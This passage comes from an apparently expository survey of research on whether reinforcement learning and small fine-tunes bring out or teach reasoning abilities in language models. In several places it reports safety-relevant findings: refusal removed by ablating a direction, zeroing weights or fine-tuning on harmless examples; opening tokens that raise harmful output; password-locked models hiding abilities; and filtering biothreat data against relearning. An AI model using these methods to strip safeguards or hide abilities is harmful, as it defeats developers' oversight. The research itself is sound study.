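| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% | 43.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |

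The first two rows compare a base model with its Instruct version, which the developer made by extensively fine-tuning that base model. The Instruct version scored 73.4% before Wang and colleagues trained it further. Training on one problem brought the base model almost to that level but added only about a point to the Instruct version, as one would expect if both kinds of training bring out the same ability. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gained a lot from one problem and considerably more from 1,209, so a single problem does not always bring out everything that a larger set can. Training on a single problem also helps least when the model almost never reaches the answer in the key.

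All the trained models' scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers saved each model at many points during training and reported the version with the best average on the same tests they were reporting. They did this for both large and small training sets, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects the individual scores.

Training on one problem is a small change only in the number of examples used. Training could adjust all the model's weights, and each step used 1,024 new attempts at the problem, for a total of about two million graded attempts over 2,000 steps. The model got the training problem right almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, its average score across six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A bonus for varied answers seems to have kept the scores rising by causing occasional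 mistakes, so that some attempts were still better than others.

By step 1,860, the model's written solutions to the wind problem had turned into gibberish in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to the test questions remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500. Its gains by then hardly came from a better understanding of the wind problem.

### One problem for many subjects

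In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (January 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether one problem could improve reasoning in subjects far from mathematics. They asked other AI models to write problems combining physics, chemistry and biology, and selected the one that required the widest range of mathematical skills. The task is to find the smallest number of photons, the particles of light, with enough energy to break every hydrogen bond holding together a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs.

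The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on this problem for 140 steps, with 2,048 attempts at each step. They then tested it on questions in eight groups of subjects, from mathematics and biology to a mixed group that included law and history. These are the averages across the eight groups:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| 8,000 mathematics problems | 19.5% |
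| About 1,000 selected mathematics problems | 25.0% |
| One ordinary mathematics problem (the best of seven) | 29.2% |
| The DNA problem | 30.8% |

The larger sets did slightly better on mathematics. Training on the DNA problem raised the MATH500 score to 71.4%, compared with 73.6% for the 8,000 problems. Across all the tests, however, the DNA problem averaged 28.2% and the 8,000 problems 24.6% when the researchers repeated both kinds of training three times. The DNA problem also did better on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it largely failed to improve mathematics on one model derived from Llama.

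The starting average of 6.4% exaggerates the improvement. On a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the untrained model scored 4.7% and the trained one 38.4%. On the whole exam, they scored 30.3% and 37.6%. The sample included 100 questions from each subject, so the difference between the untrained model's two scores is too large to be chance. The researchers probably generated or graded its answers differently. The whole exam gives a more believable gain of 7.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the 8,000 mathematics problems.

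The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a third score for the same base model on the same exam. With five solved questions in the prompt and no further training, the model scored 45.0%. The prompts differ too much to compare this fairly with the trained model's 37.6%. But if the untrained model can reach 45.0%, the trained model clearly didn't learn law, history and economics from a problem about DNA.

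The answer key for the DNA problem is slightly wrong, as it was for the wind problem. Breaking the 30 hydrogen bonds takes 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and each photon supplies 4.97 × 10⁻¹⁹. Two photons supply 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is just too little, so the right answer is three, but the key gives two. Training therefore rewarded a slightly wrong answer in both experiments, and the model still improved on other questions. This makes more sense if the model was practising habits such as working in steps, finishing and stating an answer than if it was learning the content of the problem.

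### Reasoning and dispositions side by side

The following table sets these changes beside the experiments on refusal and harmful advice:

| Change | Numbers involved | Data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: TinyLoRA (Morris and colleagues) | 13, trained | 7,500 problems | GSM8K 76% → 91% |
| Mathematics: training on one problem (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5 billion, all open to training | 1 problem, up to two million attempts | MATH500 36.0% → 73.6% |
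| Mathematics: one problem in the prompt (Wang and colleagues) | None | 1 problem with a solution | MATH500 51.0% → 75.4% |
| Many subjects: training on one problem (Li and colleagues) | About 7 billion, all open to training | 1 problem, about 290,000 attempts | MMLU-Pro 30.3% → 37.6% |
| Refusal: removing a direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Thousands, calculated from activations | Sets of harmful and harmless requests | Three Qwen models comply with 78–84% of harmful requests |
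| Refusal: removing weights (Wei and colleagues) | Up to about 200 million, set to zero | Requests used to score the weights | Compliance 0% → over 90% |
| Refusal: ordinary fine-tuning (Wei and colleagues) | 7 billion, all open to training | 50 harmless examples | Compliance reaches 91% |
| Harmful advice: one thin adapter (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) | Thousands, trained | A set of bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |

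Accuracy on mathematics problems and compliance with harmful requests are both percentages, but there is no sensible way to decide whether a 15-point change in accuracy is bigger than an 80-point change in compliance. The entries in the data column are not directly comparable either. Each of the 50 harmless examples comes with a fixed response to imitate, while the model attempted the single mathematics problem up to two million times, and each attempt was graded.

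Counts of changed numbers are comparable only when researchers trained those numbers. Setting 200 million weights to zero takes no training, but someone has to specify which 200 million. A refusal direction with 4,096 coordinates would take up 8,192 bytes at 16 bits each, over 300 times as much as the 13-number adapter. A much cruder version of the direction might work equally well, so 8,192 bytes is only an upper limit on the space it needs.

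The remaining comparison is between the two trained adapters, which have 13 numbers for mathematics and thousands for harmful advice. This difference doesn't show that reasoning is easier to change, because the harmful-advice experiments used ordinary LoRA, which cannot go below thousands of numbers. A TinyLoRA adapter might have produced the same misbehaviour with a dozen. The symmetry objection requires only that changes to reasoning can be about as small as changes to dispositions, and this is true whether size is measured in trained numbers or training examples.

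## What does reasoning training change in the model's output?

An adapter of 13 numbers can make a model better at mathematics only by changing how the model uses what it already knows. To find that change, researchers have looked at the tokens where the trained model and the original would continue the same text differently.

At each position, a language model assigns a probability p to every token it could write. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

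H = −∑ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 1.39 when four are. It is usually very low in the middle of a word or a routine calculation. It is higher where an answer could go several ways, such as at the start of a sentence that might either continue a calculation or check it. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, call a position a decision point when its entropy exceeds a set threshold. One of their experiments used a threshold of 1.2, slightly above the entropy of an even choice among three tokens.

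### How often does the trained model choose differently?

Akgül and colleagues studied four pairs of models, each a Qwen base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Three of the versions were trained with GRPO and one with PPO, an older algorithm. In each pair, the base model answered the MATH500 problems, always writing its most likely token. At every position, the researchers recorded which token the trained model would have ranked first.

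| Pair | Different token, within the base model's top five | Different token, outside the top five | Average rank in the base model | Entropy relative to unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

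The base and trained models chose different tokens at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, mostly where the base model was unsure. Where they differed, the trained model usually picked the base model's second choice. According to the paper's text, the trained model never picked a token outside the base model's top five, but the paper's table shows that it did at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

The researchers then let the base model write again and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' choices differed. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly in all four pairs. This was almost bound to happen because both models always chose their most likely token, so the substitutions reproduce the trained model's answer nearly word for word.

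Two other tests are more informative. In the first, substituting random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens did no better than leaving the base model alone, so the choice of token matters. In the second, the researchers substituted the trained model's token only at decision points and left other disagreements uncorrected. This still matched the trained model exactly in one pair, came close in another and helped substantially in the remaining two. Most disagreements that affect accuracy therefore seem to occur where the base model was already undecided.

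Akgül and colleagues also found a way to train these choices without reinforcement learning. They had each base model attempt each of 150 problems 20 times and kept 50 that it solved on some attempts but not others. They then trained an adapter to make tokens at decision points more likely if they came from a correct attempt and less likely if they came from a wrong one. At other tokens, a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

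On MATH500, this method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on about 8,000 problems. When trained only on correct attempts, the model reached 39.8%, so learning what to avoid accounted for about half of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method reached 70.6%, a little below the best reinforcement-learning version at 73.2%.

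This is strong evidence that training can work by selecting among existing options. The base model generated all the text the adapter learned from. The only new information was whether each attempt reached the right answer, which is at most one bit per attempt.

### Borrowing tokens on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar substitution on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using RLVR. Both models picked tokens at random, weighted by adjusted probabilities, so substituting tokens would not automatically reproduce the trained model's answers.

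Their hybrid used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. They also tried simpler changes:

| Method | Correct on a single attempt | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
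| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

An answer can change a lot overall even when only a small share of its tokens is altered. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens, but that is still roughly 250 per answer, and each one becomes part of the text that the base model continues. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

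One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y, each from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so 67 pairs make the first factor zero and 51 make the second zero. Both groups include (0, 0), so the right answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model never gave this answer in 16 attempts.

In one of the hybrid's answers, the base model had added 51 and 67 and was about to start a new heading when the trained model supplied the token "Wait". The base model then checked whether the families overlapped, found the shared pair and corrected the total, writing most of these steps itself. The hybrid solved this problem in 10 of 16 attempts, and the trained model solved it in 15.

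However, adding more "Waits" does not generally help. When the researchers inserted "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. In 38 successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed, only 2.6% of the changes were words that signal a pause or begin an answer, or the prefix of words such as "re-examine". About three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model was evidently better at choosing what to write at a particular point, and inserting its characteristic words by rule does not reproduce that ability.

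Swapping tokens in the opposite direction can remove the improvement. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical* with Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with GRPO. Swapping an average of 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers cut the trained model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 25.5% to about 8%, the base model's level. Most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

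Larger improvements required more changes. Borrowing about 38 tokens per answer was enough to raise the base model's accuracy above 25%. A stronger version was trained with DAPO, a method that allows larger changes. Matching it took about 280 tokens and raised accuracy above 44%.

### How much can the opening words do?

Some of the most useful changes come at the start of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

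The researchers chose these openings without an answer key, picking the ones after which a model's repeated answers agreed most often. Some other openings made Olmo write roughly twice as much but left it less accurate than with no fixed opening, so the chosen openings did more than make answers longer.

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's preferred opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same text, the two versions' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar afterwards.

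Starting Olmo's answers with "Okay" improves its mathematics because the word became a cue for the kind of text that followed it in training. "Okay" opened 83% of the AI-written examples of reasoning in the data from a late stage of Olmo's pre-training. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

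Some of the "existing options" come from the base model's training data. Before reinforcement learning began, Olmo's base model was trained on many worked examples of reasoning written by other AI models. A base model with different training data may have fewer such options for reinforcement learning to bring out. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

On AIME, opening with "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gap for Zhang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model. The two experiments used different models and training. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 460 steps, compared with 300 for the Qwen model in the other experiment. Longer training on different problems may have changed more of the later choices. An opening word can account for nearly all the improvement in some cases and only a minority of it in others.

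The opening of an answer also affects a model's dispositions. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo's base model 200 unsafe requests. It produced harmful content in 0.2% of cases when its answer began with the opening that worked best for mathematics, and in 42.4% when they changed only the punctuation and spacing around "Okay". A change of one or two tokens can bring out better reasoning or make a model more willing to give dangerous help, as the symmetry objection would lead us to expect.

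### Likely tokens can add up to an unlikely solution

Training can greatly raise a model's success rate even if the trained model usually picks the base model's second choice, because a solution can depend on many choices in a row. Suppose a problem has ten decision points, and the base model picks a good token at each one 30% of the time. If these choices are independent and all ten have to be good, it succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six times in a million. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time.

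Real choices are not independent, and a model can often recover from a bad one, but the example still shows how a slight, consistent shift can have a large effect. It also shows that every token in a solution can be plausible for the base model even though the model would almost never write the whole solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the base model already gave the right solutions higher probability overall and only needed to produce its most likely answers more often. They used power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

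On MATH500, this sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gap in three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, so reinforcement learning had evidently done more on AIME than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies. But the sharpening method may partly explain the poor result, because the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

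The trained model also favored some individual tokens that the base model was unlikely to write. Meng and colleagues looked at positions where the two models' probabilities differed clearly, and checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's top choice. Almost none of these tokens had a base probability below 1% when the model was trained with ordinary GRPO, but about 5% did when it was trained with DAPO.

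"Selection among existing options" describes most individual tokens well, but it fits some trained models better than others. The DAPO version was much more accurate and made more choices that the base model would rarely make. The rare choices may not explain the extra accuracy, because the two versions differed in other ways. Swapping only the rare tokens could test this directly.

### Learning when to use a skill

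A change in a single token, such as from "So" to "Wait", could reflect a larger change of approach. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the effects of training in terms of steps such as checking a result, setting a smaller goal or abandoning an approach.

The researchers averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence it wrote. They then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. For each category, they trained a steering vector, called a category vector, to make the base model take that kind of reasoning step.

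In the combined system, the base model wrote until its next token differed from the trained model's. A classifier then used the trained model's activations to choose a kind of reasoning step. The program added the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, and the base model wrote the next token. The trained model thus determined when to use each kind of step, but the base model had to carry it out.

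For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the gap on three sets of mathematics problems. For four models trained by distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, the paper reports an average of 11%. That figure matches the average for two of the sets, GSM8K and MATH500. The average across all three sets is about 8.5%.

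The clearest comparison comes from three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar accuracy:

| Training | Gap recovered on GSM8K | Gap recovered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| A stronger model's solutions | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% |

The vectors themselves matter. In tests on two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

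Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation also changes the steps. If so, reasoning training partly changes what a model tends to do, which makes its competence harder to separate from its goals.

The evidence for the first half of the conclusion is good but incomplete. The hybrid uses the trained model throughout, and the small network that sets each vector's strength also learned from the trained model's tokens. Even with this help, the hybrid closed only 50% to 60% of the gap on MATH500 for the two largest models trained with reinforcement learning. The second half is less certain, because the vectors may be a poor way to reproduce what distillation changed.

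Distillation can also build on something already in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with an existing version trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers ran the base model over text that the distilled model had written. They averaged its activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracked, and subtracted its average activations elsewhere. Adding this direction to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" more often. Neither this direction nor a similar one taken from the distilled model had that effect when added to the base model.

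The base model therefore already represented something that could trigger backtracking, but only the distilled model backtracked in response to it. Training seems to have given an existing representation a new effect. This is more than choosing among things the base model already did, but less than building the whole skill from nothing. The direction was often active when no backtracking followed, so it is at most one part of the mechanism, and Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models.

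### Can the trained model solve anything new?

Another way to find out what training adds is to give the base model many more attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is q, its chance of solving the problem at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@k can therefore reveal abilities that single attempts usually miss.

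Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

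With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to GSM8K problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. The same was true of five of six difficult AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. The base model could thus solve most of these problems through valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't extend its abilities. They found that distillation could extend a model's abilities.

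Training can make a model more accurate on average but reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Its average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from about 96% to 50%.

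*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems the base model rarely solves. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, more than 90% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution to reinforce. Training on other problems can also make the rare solution even less likely.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME, but their hybrid avoided it. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. The trained model's token choices were evidently more useful than you would expect from its own pass@256. Using them at selected points and sampling from the base model elsewhere kept more variety in the answers.

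Later results make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve:

- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tracked individual problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Averaged over five mathematics tests, with 256 attempts per problem, GRPO training led to 5.4% of problems being newly solved and 6.3% being lost. Similar totals can therefore hide changes in both directions, though chance may explain some of them.
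- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for computer programs. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the starting model solved one.
- Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied models that use tools over several steps. The trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of such problems that the model could solve.

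The length of training may also matter. *AuXSpec* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak. This fits the idea that a short run mainly brings out the abilities that are easiest to reach, while a long run can build on its earlier improvements.

Even so, a model in ordinary RLVR learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that arranging the training problems in a deliberate order, called a curriculum, can help a model get past this limit.

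The evidence for Yue and colleagues' conclusion is strongest for fairly short training on mathematics that starts from a strong base model. The evidence is weaker for tool use, specialised programming tasks and prolonged training. In *AuXSpec*, the starting model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the trained model did with eight. That is a large practical improvement, even if the starting model would have found some of the missing solutions with more attempts.

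No number of failed attempts can prove that a model can't solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts on average, it will almost certainly fail every time in a test of 256 attempts, but almost certainly succeed at least once in ten million.

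## How can bringing out an ability be told from teaching one?

Failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks an ability, so some researchers measure how much information someone has to add before the model performs well. Bringing out an ability should take much less information than teaching one, because the model already has most of what it needs.

### The shortest program that does the job

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes this idea precise. A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

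C(T_δ) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ.

A program that solved 90% of school word problems from scratch would be very long, since it would need to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. Now let the program use a language model with weights θ, without counting the size of the model. The length of the shortest such program is C(T_δ | θ), and the difference between the two lengths,

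I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information that the model holds about the task. If a task takes ten million bits without a model and 5,000 bits with one, the model holds 9,995,000 of the ten million.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers wrote many programs and recorded how long each was and how well it scored. Some contained a prompt, some compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, and some a ready-made adapter. The length of a program that works is an upper limit on the complexity, since a shorter one may exist.

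The pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The last six points required a program about 275 times as long, so any claim about how little information an ability takes has to specify the score.

After post-training, a model needs a much shorter program to reach a high score. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model. But the developers had included training data for both tests in their post-training,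 which may account for part of the drop. Post-training could have taught the models something or only made what they knew easier to reach, and either would shorten the program needed for a good score.

The researchers did not measure I(T_δ; θ) itself, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that does mathematics without a language model. It is safe to assume that this program is far longer than 151 kilobytes, but the same assumption would need an argument for less familiar tasks.

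### The price of an aim

The same definition works for aims. The inputs are situations, and the scoring rule rewards whatever advances the aim, such as getting people to use less electricity. A program written from scratch to pursue this aim would need language, knowledge of household appliances and some skill at persuasion. With a model that follows instructions, the program can be little more than a prompt: "In every answer, try to get people to use less electricity." That is 59 characters, or 472 bits at eight bits per character.

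A small addition was enough because the model already held most of what the program needed. This doesn't show that the model cared about electricity beforehand, or that its aims are separate from its competence. A short prompt can improve a mathematics score for the same reason.

Comparing how large a change is needed to give the same model each of two aims is more informative. If both aims draw on the same knowledge and skills, something else must explain any difference in the size of the change. The model may already lean towards one aim, one may take longer to describe, or earlier training may have made the model resist one.

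The definition also implies that a general aim requires at least as long a program as a narrow one, provided that "general" means reaching the target score in every kind of situation. Any program that passes in every situation also passes in medical ones, so the shortest program for medicine can't be longer than the shortest program for everything. However, a disposition that appears only in medical situations may require a longer program than a general one, because the program has to specify the boundary. This may be part of why the effects of fine-tuning on bad medical advice spread to other subjects, since the examples specify the bad advice but don't specify where it should stop.

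### Counting the bits in the training data

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that researchers can compute from ordinary training records. In its explanation, two people, Alice and Bob, start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer with probability one half takes one bit and an answer with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers take fewer bits.

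Some of the bits that Alice sends reflect uncertainty that training never removes. The excess description length subtracts them:

EDL = total bits sent − n × L,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average number of bits that the final model needs for a new answer. What remains is the information that went into the model and helps it with questions it hasn't seen.

Suppose a model can already do a task but has no information about which task it faces. The first answer takes 5 bits to encode, and each later one takes 0.1. The EDL is 4.9 bits regardless of the number of examples, so the EDL per example falls from 0.49 bits with ten examples to 0.049 with a hundred.

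Now suppose the model has to learn the task, and each answer takes 5 bits to send until example 500 and 0.1 bits afterwards. With a hundred examples it has learned nothing that generalises, so the EDL is zero. With a thousand, Alice sends 2,550 bits, of which 100 reflect remaining uncertainty, so the EDL is 2,450 bits, or 2.45 per example. According to Donoway and colleagues, an EDL per example that falls from the start is the mark of elicitation, while one that rises for a while suggests teaching.

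One of their toy models explains how a single example can have such a large effect. In it, a learner can apply 1,024 rules and assigns them equal probability. An example that fits only one of the rules then removes ten bits of uncertainty. A pre-trained model might be in this position if it can already apply many rules and only has to identify the one the user wants.

A yes-or-no label can't supply more than one bit on average, so Donoway and colleagues go too far when they say that it can have far more mutual information with the rule than its own entropy. If only one rule in 1,024 predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule, but that answer comes up only once in 1,024 times. The toy model works better for fine-tuning on full solutions, which contain many tokens and can carry many bits.

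Another of their toy models represents teaching. A task depends on separate concepts, and each example illustrates one of them, chosen at random. With 100 concepts, it takes about 519 examples on average for every concept to appear at least once. No single example can replace the rest, because each covers only one concept.

The best evidence that the measure tracks a real difference comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues first taught a model multiplication. They report that this made a later task look like elicitation instead of teaching, and reduced the information the task needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on several families of models, also found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. Counts of trained parameters give similar evidence. In *Quantifying Elicitation of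 Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and its fully fine-tuned version, while closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands.

The measure covers supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to most of the reasoning experiments, which used reinforcement learning. Its result also depends on the training method. It can fail to distinguish an ability from a format, since a model that has just learned to write "The answer is" will predict the answers better. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

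The formula is the same whether the answers are solutions to equations or reckless medical advice. In either case, a low EDL would suggest that the model was already close to doing the algebra or giving the advice.

### Abilities that researchers hid themselves

Nobody knows for certain which abilities an ordinary model has. Researchers have got around this by putting an ability into a model, hiding it, and then trying to recover it.

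*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used artificial tasks simple enough for the researchers to trace what happened inside the model. This let them identify the "wrapper" that can hide an ability until further training revives it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, researchers trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A little fine-tuning brought out the locked abilities without the password. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues used locked models to compare elicitation methods.

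These experiments confirm that a small change can restore an ability that looks absent. But they can't show that a small change works only when the ability is hidden, because that requires testing models that never had the ability.

### Abilities that the model never had

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by filtering the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on tests of knowledge about biological threats, but about the same on unrelated tests.

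The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, across 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it, for more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and then received safety training to suppress it. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

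Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text separates elicitation from teaching especially well. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, instead of text about biological threats. Models whose training data had been filtered to exclude that subject learned nothing about it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that only scrambles a model's knowledge, quickly stopped working in the models that relied on it. WikiText could hardly have taught those models the subject, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights.

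This test depends on whether the training data contain what the model later produces, not on the size of the change. Wei and colleagues' experiment on refusal passes it too. Fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples made a model comply with harmful requests, although none of the examples showed it doing so. The model's readiness to comply must have come from its earlier training.

Filtering removed specific knowledge of biology but left the models' general ability to read and reason about it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one.

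Filtering training data makes an ability take more computing power to learn, and how much more depends on what the filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with whole documents filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When individual tokens were filtered out instead, the fraction fell to one seven-thousandth. Even a little missed text can matter a lot. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from stray phrases. So it is hard to be sure that anything is completely absent from a large training set.

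In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a much less reassuring result for filtering. They removed a fifth of the training tokens, chosen for their medical content, and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting papers is a weaker test than answering questions about biological threats, because a model can improve partly by learning how medical papers are written. The models and filters also differed. Still, the contrast with 305 million tokens shows how much the answer depends on what counts as having the ability.

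Glarou and Jaggi then made the ability harder to restore without removing any more data. At every fiftieth step of pre-training, they trained the model to predict a batch of medical documents worse. Undoing the effect took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times as many as before. So a model can need a lot of fine-tuning either because it lacked data or because its training obstructed the ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead trained models to gather knowledge of a subject in weights that the developer could remove. Fine-tuning restored the knowledge slowly, even after the researchers allowed for the model's slightly weaker general knowledge.

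### When cheap training fails for other reasons

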